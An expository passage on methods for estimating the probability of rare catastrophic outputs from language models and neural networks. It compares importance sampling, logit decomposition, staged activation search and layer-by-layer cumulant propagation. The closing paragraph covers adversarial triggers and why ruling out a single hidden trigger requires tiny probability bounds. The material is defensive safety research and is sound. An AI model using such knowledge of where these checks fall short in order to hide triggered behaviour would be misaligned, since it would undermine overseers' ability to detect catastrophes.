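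In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by quadratic logit decomposition, and both beat ordinary sampling. But they first adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate.

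Their own method reaches a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event might become nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At every step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token and makes random changes to them, guided by a distribution fitted to normal activations. Its errors on a logarithmic scale were smaller than those of quadratic logit decomposition at all three model sizes, but quadratic logit decomposition did better when the score penalised underestimates heavily. The second comparison seems more relevant to catastrophic failures, where a falsely reassuring estimate is the main danger. The new method produced some severe underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu trace to a poor fit in the tails of the activation distribution.

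A more ambitious approach uses no samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with a known input distribution and calculate how each layer changes it. They track the means of the activations, how pairs of activations vary together, and some higher-order statistics called cumulants. Like a convex relaxation, this method passes a description through the network layer by layer, but it describes typical activations instead of covering all possible ones.

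For simple networks with random weights, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that the method can reach a given small error with less computation than sampling, and that this advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. They also tested it on rare events in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. That many samples would almost always miss such an event. The advantage shrinks with depth, and at eight layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They leave trained networks as an open problem. Training gives the weights a structure that random weights lack, and they expect to need information about the training process to account for it.

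Even an accurate estimate applies only to its input distribution, and an attacker doesn't draw prompts from that distribution. Wu and Hilton suggest making the distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability, then checking whether the model would ever cause a catastrophe on it. In a uniform distribution over 20-token prompts with a vocabulary of 100,000, each prompt has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. To rule out even a single trigger, researchers would need to show that the probability of catastrophe is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far smaller than any probability in these experiments. They would also need an upper bound, because an estimate of zero could be wrong.
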